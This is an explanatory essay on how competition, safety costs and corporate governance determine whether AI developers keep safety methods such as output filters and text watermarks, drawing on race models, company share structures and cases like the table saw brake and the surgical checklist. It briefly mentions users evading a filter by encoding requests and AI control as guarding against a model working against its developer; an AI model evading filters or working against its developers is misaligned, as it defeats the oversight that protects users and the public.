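# How incentives and company governance keep AI safety methods in use, or fail to

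## What it takes for a safety method to stay in use

A safety method is any technique, test or procedure meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less likely to cause harm. Some methods shape a model during training, while others test it before release or monitor it afterward. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely decide for themselves which methods to apply, to which products and for how long. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to describe their procedures publicly, but the companies still make the daily choices. Whether a method protects anyone therefore depends on what the company and its people stand to gain or lose by using it, and on corporate governance, the rules for who holds which powers in a company.

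### From a working method to a lasting one

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the stages. A company sells a chatbot, and its researchers build a filter for it. The filter is a second, smaller model that checks every answer before the user sees it and blocks those that would help someone make a weapon. It delays each answer by half a second and occasionally blocks a harmless reply to a chemistry student.

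Researchers must first show that a chatbot's safety filter works. They send the chatbot a thousand dangerous requests, with and without the filter, and count the harmful answers. If the count falls from 200 to 10, the filter works for that model and that kind of request. The result may not hold for the next model, or for users who learn to phrase their requests in code.

Then the company must adopt it. Someone with authority over the product has to require that answers pass through the filter, and has to accept the delay, the computing bill and the complaints. The company may adopt it only partially, running the filter in the public app but not in the version that business customers build into their own software.

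Keeping a safety method in use is a separate achievement from adopting it, because the method has to last through new products, new managers and commercial pressure. Suppose a company adds a filter that delays each of its chatbot's answers by half a second. A year later, a rival's chatbot answers faster, the manager who ordered the filter has left, and the company is preparing a voice product, for which half a second is a long delay. Even if nobody abolishes the filter, an engineer can raise the threshold at which it blocks an answer, or the company can release the voice product without it.

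Outsiders, finally, must be able to tell that the filter still runs. This is hard because users see only the answers. If a company can switch the filter off unnoticed, it can do so without risking customers or its reputation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks developers for answers that a stranger could check: a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to call a halt that someone has used or tested. For the filter, these might be the responsible manager's name, the day it went live, the share of answers it reads and the result of the last trial.

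Some access of this sort may be coming. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to the same step. An evaluator with such access could notice that the filter was off, but might have no power to turn it back on. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

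### What safety costs

Safety cost is the money, computing power, speed, product quality or market share that a developer gives up by using a safety method. Researchers often call it the alignment tax, after alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion site, defines the tax more narrowly as the additional cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes a worst case in which a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI, but says the real cost will probably be lower.

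Alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get companies and governments to accept it, through persuasion or agreements among them. The other is to reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to reduce it when they were training language models on human feedback in 2022. They warned that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", in a passage quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry.

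The burden of a safety method depends largely on how widely the developer applies it. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues for reserving burdensome methods for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a quick preliminary check sent only one answer in a hundred to the invented filter, the average delay would drop from 0.5 seconds to 0.005 seconds, plus the time the check takes. The check would have to be reliable, because any dangerous answer it missed would never reach the filter.

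Testing a model before release is a one-time expense, while a filter adds expense and delay to every answer for as long as it runs. Each budget round, and each unfavourable speed comparison with a rival, therefore gives someone a new reason to ask whether the filter is worth having.

### Who decides inside a developer

Researchers build and test the filter. Their standing depends mostly on findings that colleagues respect, and those who work on safety are doing their job when they find a reason for delay. Product teams release the model to customers, and their managers tend to judge them by launch dates, users and revenue, all of which the filter can hurt. The chief executive has to weigh the researchers' concerns against the product teams' while keeping customers, investors and scarce staff from leaving for a rival. The board of directors, which oversees the chief executive, is a small group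 that meets a few times a year and will probably see the filter only as a line in a report, if at all.

Most of these people have the same financial incentive, because AI companies pay staff partly in stock. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of public trading, 19 November 2026, Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At the public offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), that is nearly $20 billion each. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to be someone whose pay and promotion do not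 depend on its going through. Few employees who hold company stock can fully meet that condition.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from several departments reviews one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who make these decisions also answer for the company's growth. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers the risk of a deployed model acceptable.

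Rosenbacke and colleagues strongly emphasize this difference between recommending a stop and ordering one. They use the example of a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from the controller at any station keeps the rocket on the ground. The Safety Advisory Group has no such veto. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI does, since it can halt a model's release, as the Not For Private Gain campaign points out in its *November update*.

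Microsoft's arrangement is more elaborate. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes a committee of about 40 senior researchers and engineers that develops the company's AI doctrine, and a separate office that reviews the riskier uses. The office has handled more than 900 submissions, some of which went to the chief executive. A council of senior managers reports to a board committee through the chief executive, who therefore stands between the reviewers and the directors.

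Outside graders look for much the same features. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether a company names an owner for every key risk, has a risk committee of managers that meets regularly, and sets out how it makes go/no-go decisions. One company scored 90% for its committee, 75% for its decision rules, and 0% for risk owners, which its framework did not mention.

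A written procedure does not settle what a company will do as a launch date approaches. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, allege that the safety team asked for more time for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and that the company overrode the request in order to launch ahead of a competitor. This is one side's account, but it illustrates the kind of decision at issue, where nobody disputes that the test is useful and the disagreement is over how many days to spend on it.

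### Company law in brief

A corporation is a legal person owned by its shareholders. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation with a US state, very often Delaware. Lawyers also call this document the corporate charter, which is unrelated to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The certificate sets out the company's purpose and its classes of shares, and changing it normally takes a proposal from the directors and a shareholder vote. The bylaws, which rank below the certificate, are internal rules on matters such as meetings, committees and officers, and in most companies the directors can change them alone. Management can usually rewrite a safety policy on the company's website without asking the shareholders, because the policy is not part of the certificate or the bylaws.

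Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. They owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests above their own. From the duty of loyalty, Delaware's courts have derived a duty of oversight, under which a board must maintain systems to monitor risks critical to the business. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* writes that this duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions". A board that studied a careful report on the invented filter and then agreed to remove it would probably have met this duty. Directors of an ordinary corporation work for the shareholders' financial benefit, while directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance that benefit against a public purpose named in its certificate of incorporation.

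A share usually carries two rights, a claim on the company's profits and a vote, and a company can separate them by issuing several classes. Anthropic went unusually far in this. Its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provides for five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
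| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

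Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The trust chooses most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through their single share. Unequal votes are now common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

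A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and it may earn money but may not pay profits out to owners. Its directors must serve its stated mission, and a state's attorney general can step in if they abandon it. Because a nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, it has trouble raising the sums that frontier AI requires. It can, however, control a for-profit company by holding shares or special voting rights in it.

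### The main developers in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It has traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and held 26% of its equity in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). OpenAI is still private. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that it had made a preliminary filing for a listing but had not decided on a date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the listing in 2027.

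xAI, which develops the Grok models, has changed form more than once. It became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. It now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation that went public in June 2026. In SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that one class of its shares carries ten votes each and elects a majority of the board. Parekh puts Musk's portion of the votes at 84%.

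Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary listed corporations. Alphabet owns Google, which includes Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini. The Future of Life Institute classes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies.

These legal forms determine who may choose, instruct and dismiss the people who decide whether to use filters. None of the forms contains a rule about filters, so those people can decide either way. This leaves open why a company would drop a safety method that works, and what could prevent it from doing so.

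## Why competition can leave a working method unused

A company that is losing customers to faster rivals may remove its chatbot's safety filter even though everyone there agrees that the filter works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a model's release for more tests also risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. How much safety a developer will give up depends on how close its nearest rival is and how much it would mind losing. A small mathematical model makes this relationship precise.

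### A race in which safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

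A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, since its payoff from winning is s. But the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own safety level just below s − D, which would give the runner-up a payoff of about s − D. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of seeing a rival succeed. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore picks the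 highest level that meets this condition:

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to overtake, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5) by staying behind. If the leader is more careful and chooses 0.6, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff is then also just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The leader's extra caution loses it the race, and the chance of disaster is still about 60%.

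A rule forcing both teams to use complete safety would not change who wins, but it would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a general formula in which a team's average payoff, before it knows its place in the race, is a fixed fraction of the expected safety level. Racing leaves every team worse off, and no team can prevent this by being careful alone.

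Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger and, more surprisingly, so does information about capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas put the chance of disaster at 50% for two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and at 67% for two fully informed teams. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

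### The price of safety

In that model, one unit of safety always costs one unit of capability. Armstrong and colleagues did not vary the price, so what follows is an addition to their paper. Let each unit of safety cost k units of capability, which makes a team's score c − ks. To overtake, the runner-up must now go below s − D/k, and the same comparison of payoffs gives:

s = min(1, D/(ke))

Halving k doubles s, until s reaches 1.

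| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Cost per unit of safety (k) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

The addition is consistent with the original model. Dividing every score by k shows that reducing how much safety slows a team has the same effect as widening the spread of capabilities, and a wider spread lowered the risk in every version Armstrong and colleagues examined.

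Researchers can therefore make a company safer by reducing the burden of a method, even if the company cares no more about safety than before. But if two teams are exactly level, D is zero, and s is also zero unless the method imposes no burden at all.

### Who bears the harm, and who pays to avoid it

The teams in this model choose only once, and they have no regulator and no customers who would pay extra for a safe product. The model also assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster. This overstates developers' incentive to be careful, because much of the harm from real AI systems falls on people who neither built nor bought them. Economists call such harm an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in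 the cost of developing the product.

An externality can lead a company to leave a safety method unused even if the company has no competitors. Suppose the chatbot filter costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm, of which $1 million would have fallen on the company in lawsuits and lost business. Society as a whole gains $8 million from the filter, but the company loses $1 million by running it. The Report adds that developers have even less reason to spend on safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

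Some of the harm from carelessness does fall on the careless developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds, in which developers that ignore safety procedures move faster and avoid the expense, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If cutting corners doubled a developer's expected winnings, for example, a more than 50% chance of such a setback would leave it worse off on average. This risk restrains a developer only if the setback is likely to come before the race ends and would hit the company that took the risk.

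Customers can push in the same direction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. A chatbot that gives travellers bad legal advice loses the agency money and damages its reputation. An agency that prevents such accidents lowers its costs and wins sales from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

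Tsoy limits this result to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. The exclusion matters because a travel agency has good reason to pay for a filter against bad advice, but a filter against weapons instructions mostly protects people who will never be the agency's customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that a developer's commercial strategy may also lead users to demand more safety or less.

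### Races in which developers can respond to each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so none can slow down and see whether a rival follows. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep developing for as long as they like, where each sees at once if the other stops for good. Continuing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose one more month would raise profits by 2% and carry a 3% risk of disaster. Each firm would then prefer to stop if the other did too. Because its rival would see it stop, each firm can expect the rival to follow, so the race ends at a definite point.

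That outcome requires good information and some trust. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may fall behind, and both may keep racing until disaster. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. The 2013 finding about information is therefore a weak argument for secrecy, though Fudenberg and Koh find a drawback to openness. When firms can quickly detect a stop, each has more reason to wait for the other to stop first.

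Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), makes safety research a direct part of the race. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the most capable model gets ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back to let safety knowledge catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can occur. Faster progress in safety makes restraint possible under more conditions, because firms give up less by waiting. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other notices.

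These two models have only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused one. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". With more competitors, each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed and less into safety. This would explain how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster.

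*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effects of competition and the externality, which usually operate together. Its model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. When Gan removes the contest for first place and the externality in turn, and averages the results over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

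The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. Gan also set how strongly developers compete so that those racing put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't independently show that companies race this hard, and it is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, if every developer kept racing but raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but lets the companies develop AI as fast as they like, and in the model it does not slow the race.

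Economists disagree about how much one company can achieve by holding back. According to UChicago Harris's summary of a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down too if one firm convincingly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's calibration, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Some developers' safety policies let them relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it.

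A rival's lead can even encourage caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantages of being first can lead firms to release too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a competitor's experience. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which studies races between states, finds that the lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

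There is less experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race. The state of the competition explained the players' unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk did. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result suggests that warnings about danger may have little effect on someone who is losing.

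### Could safety research make matters worse?

Most of these models apply the same rules to every developer. A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, considers what happens if only cautious developers pay for new safety methods. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

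1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the methods that outside researchers produce.

If all four hold, each new method slows down the cautious companies, and investment and AI-assisted research then widen the gap until the reckless companies are far ahead. By this reasoning, strong research with weak policy is the worst combination, and the post's author thinks it is the current one. Weak research with weak policy is better, because cautious companies stay close enough to take the lead through luck or a breakthrough. Strong research with strong policy is best, because every company then has to pass the same tests. The author wants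 more money and people to go into lobbying, ideally without cuts to research.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because it also depends on the amounts. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to finish first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if the cautious one wins and 50% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 35%. A new method halves the cautious developer's risk to 10%, but only that developer uses it, and using it causes a delay. If the delay cuts the cautious developer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, the overall risk falls to 32%. If its chance drops to 30%, the overall risk rises to 38%. The method raises the overall risk only if it pushes the cautious developer's chance below 37.5%. That would be a large drop for one method to cause, but twenty methods together might cause it.

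The first premise is doubtful as a general rule. Better models do attract investment and help with research, but a leader cannot easily keep what it learns to itself. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, points out that competitors rapidly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds them up too. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that advances also leak through new hires, gossip at parties and hacking. A lead may still grow if AI comes to do most of the research, but the premise holds only if the leader makes advances faster than they leak.

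The post calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* discusses an estimate that proposed American safety rules would add only 1–2% to costs, based on about $25 million for testing against $25 billion for training runs. It objects that the estimate holds only if companies can keep the required work separate from everything else they do. A cheap test can still take weeks, and a failed one may mean retraining the model. Methods vary widely in cost, so the premise may hold for only some of them.

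According to the post, investors reinforce the second premise by preferring reckless companies. But Anthropic, which the post treats as cautious, has raised many billions of dollars. This counts against the idea that investors avoid cautious companies, although they may have invested for Anthropic's revenue growth and ignored its safety work. A better example in the post is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

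The third premise is nearly true by definition, but a developer may take more risks when its safety tools improve. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies respond to a safety breakthrough by building more powerful and riskier systems, much as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. Competition can make this effect, called risk compensation, strong enough to cancel the whole benefit. Risk compensation is most likely among companies that are already somewhat careful. A company that cares little about safety is already building the most powerful system it can, so a safety improvement can only lower its risk. Modeling Cooperation regards a net increase in danger as possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice.

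The record on the fourth premise, uneven adoption, is mixed. The leading developers all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* attributes this to competition, because the technique made models more useful as well as less toxic. A method that improves the product spreads even to companies with no interest in safety, and a method that costs almost nothing may spread too. The premise is much more plausible for methods that are expensive and don't benefit customers, which may include many of those that matter most for catastrophic risk.

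A cautious developer also does not have to adopt every method that researchers publish. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which cares about the right risks but has a competitor close behind, so it picks the methods that reduce risk most for the time and resources they take. Such a developer would reject a method if the delay it caused did more harm than the method did good, so new research could only improve its options. The backfire argument therefore holds only if cautious companies misjudge this tradeoff or adopt methods for other reasons, such as pressure from their staff.

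*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* raises a similar worry for a different reason. It argues that company leaders will not release a model while they can see that it has a serious problem, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Here the harm comes from companies using the research, and the remedy is to work on the hidden problems or make them visible. I find no measurement of either effect in this literature, which relies on arguments from plausible incentives.

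The most direct reply to the EA Forum post is that regulation depends on research. A government cannot require a test that nobody has invented, and in the post's own best case, researchers and policymakers work together. Research into cheaper methods also lowers the cost of compliance, which should weaken the industry's case against regulation. But Redwood Research warns that a company under pressure from regulators or the public will choose measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Lawmakers have to name their measures in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify. Redwood Research therefore sees an advantage in AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer. Outsiders can check these methods more reliably than a model's goals, even at a company that has little interest in making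 the methods work.

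## Working safety methods that were shelved or faded

The race models show what companies would do under stated assumptions. The record of what organizations have done with working safety methods is short in AI but much longer in medicine and product safety, where hospitals and regulators have counted injuries for decades. Some methods are never used, some are adopted only on paper while the work goes on much as before, and some come into use and stay.

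### OpenAI's text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words. It lets the developer check later whether its model probably wrote a passage, which helps against cheating and deception. A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a random number to choose among possible next tokens according to their probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next. Watermarking replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words match it more often than expected by chance.

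*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's version. To choose each token in a simple setup, the system draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a three-round knockout between them. In each round, every remaining candidate gets a score of 0 or 1 based on the key and the previous four tokens, and the higher score in each pair wins. Watermarked text therefore has a higher average score than ordinary text, which averages about 0.5. Short passages have too few words to tell the two apart, and text can't be watermarked where only one continuation is correct.

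In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating its text watermark for roughly two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project told the paper, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The watermark was 99.9% effective when there was enough text, according to internal documents described in Thurrott's *OpenAI Built Text Watermarking Solution to Detect AI-Generated Content*.

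The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users surveyed thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that a watermark would put its vendor at a disadvantage and still not work, since a determined cheat could switch to another chatbot.

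OpenAI gave different reasons in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) and did not mention losing users. The company wrote that its text watermark survived local paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. It also worried about stigmatizing people who use AI because English is not their first language, and about how many false alarms even a low error rate would produce across so much text.

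Later events suggest that the technical worries were real but not decisive. Google DeepMind tested its watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, found no loss of quality and kept it in the product. Even with a large rival using watermarks, OpenAI held back for two more years, as did most of the industry. As late as August 2026, the blogger Goedecke knew of no provider except Google that said it watermarked text.

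Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable by machine, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to a code of practice on how to do it, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text that month and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models too. OpenAI followed on 5 October "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

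OpenAI did only part of what Anthropic did. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that ChatGPT's text carries a watermark by default only in the EU, that business customers elsewhere have to switch it on, and that only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector catches about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. At that setting, a university that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about ten.

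The watermark OpenAI released in 2026 still had the weaknesses the company had cited in 2024. Computing power and text quality were not the obstacle, as a study for the European Commission (2026) found that marking text takes little computing power compared with generating it and does not significantly lower its quality. However, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared methods and found none that met all four of the EU's criteria, which cover quality, detectability, robustness and whether different companies' systems work together.

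Anthropic's experience is an imperfect test of the 30% figure from OpenAI's survey. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, but Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* reported no evidence of material losses. However, OpenAI's survey asked about a rival without watermarks, and by August 2026 the law had led Claude's main rivals to promise to add them.

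### A brake for table saws

The inventor Steve Gass had a working brake for table saws in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The saw monitors an electrical signal in the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers the brake, leaving a minor cut instead of a severe injury. Established manufacturers declined to license the device, and Gass's company, SawStop, sold its own saws.

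In April 2003 Gass and others petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set a performance standard for all table saws (CPSC, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, 2023). The agency did not start a rulemaking until 2011. In 2017 it proposed that when a test probe representing a finger approached the blade at one metre per second, the saw should cut no more than 3.5 mm into it. It revised the proposal in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it was dropping the rule, and it formally withdrew it that September, 22 years after the petition (CPSC, 2025).

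ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* reports that the agency had estimated the rule would prevent or lessen more than 49,000 treated injuries a year. Manufacturers preferred a voluntary standard that relied on modular guards, which protect people only while they leave them on. The agency's figures showed no fall in injuries under that standard from 2010 to 2018.

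ENR, a construction magazine, names cost and patents as the main obstacles to wider use. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, warned that saws would more than double in price and that some companies would leave the market. The association has an interest in the outcome, but a large price rise is plausible for cheap saws. The patents are a more awkward problem because if one company controls the best-known way to comply, a safety rule can make its competitors dependent on it, and the company asking for the rule stands to profit. CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, objected to rules that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition" when he announced the withdrawal of several rules at once, according to the agency.

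Text watermarking fared differently from the saw brake partly because Google DeepMind published its method and made it available. Anthropic could adopt a version of it within weeks of the legal deadline, whereas a saw manufacturer convinced of the brake's value still had to reach an agreement with SawStop or design around its patents.

### The surgical checklist

A method can also spread quickly without changing much. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, including checks that the team has the right patient and procedure. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and others introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and compared patients before and after. The results, published in 2009, were so good that Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to publicly report their use of checklists.

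Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this mandate as a natural experiment. They compared a three-month period ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist with one starting three months after, covering more than 215,000 procedures in total.

| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
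|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in different countries | 101, in one province |
| Setting | Pilot project | Mandatory public reporting |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Researchers from both studies debated the difference in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and Dimick doubt that the checklist saved so many lives. Modern hospitals already required most of its steps, and nobody has shown that any one of them lowers mortality. Before-and-after studies also count other improvements from the same period as effects of the checklist. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to use it, for the sake of teamwork and staff satisfaction.

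Haynes and Gawande reply that Ontario tested a mandate more than the checklist. They also object that the study measured outcomes too soon and included many minor outpatient operations, in which patients rarely die. The paper's own figures weaken both objections. Results were similar over longer and shorter intervals. The inpatient death rate started at 1.71%, close to that of the eight hospitals in the pilot. It fell to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, compared with nearly half in the pilot. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, so a modest benefit under that mandate is possible, but a halving is very unlikely.

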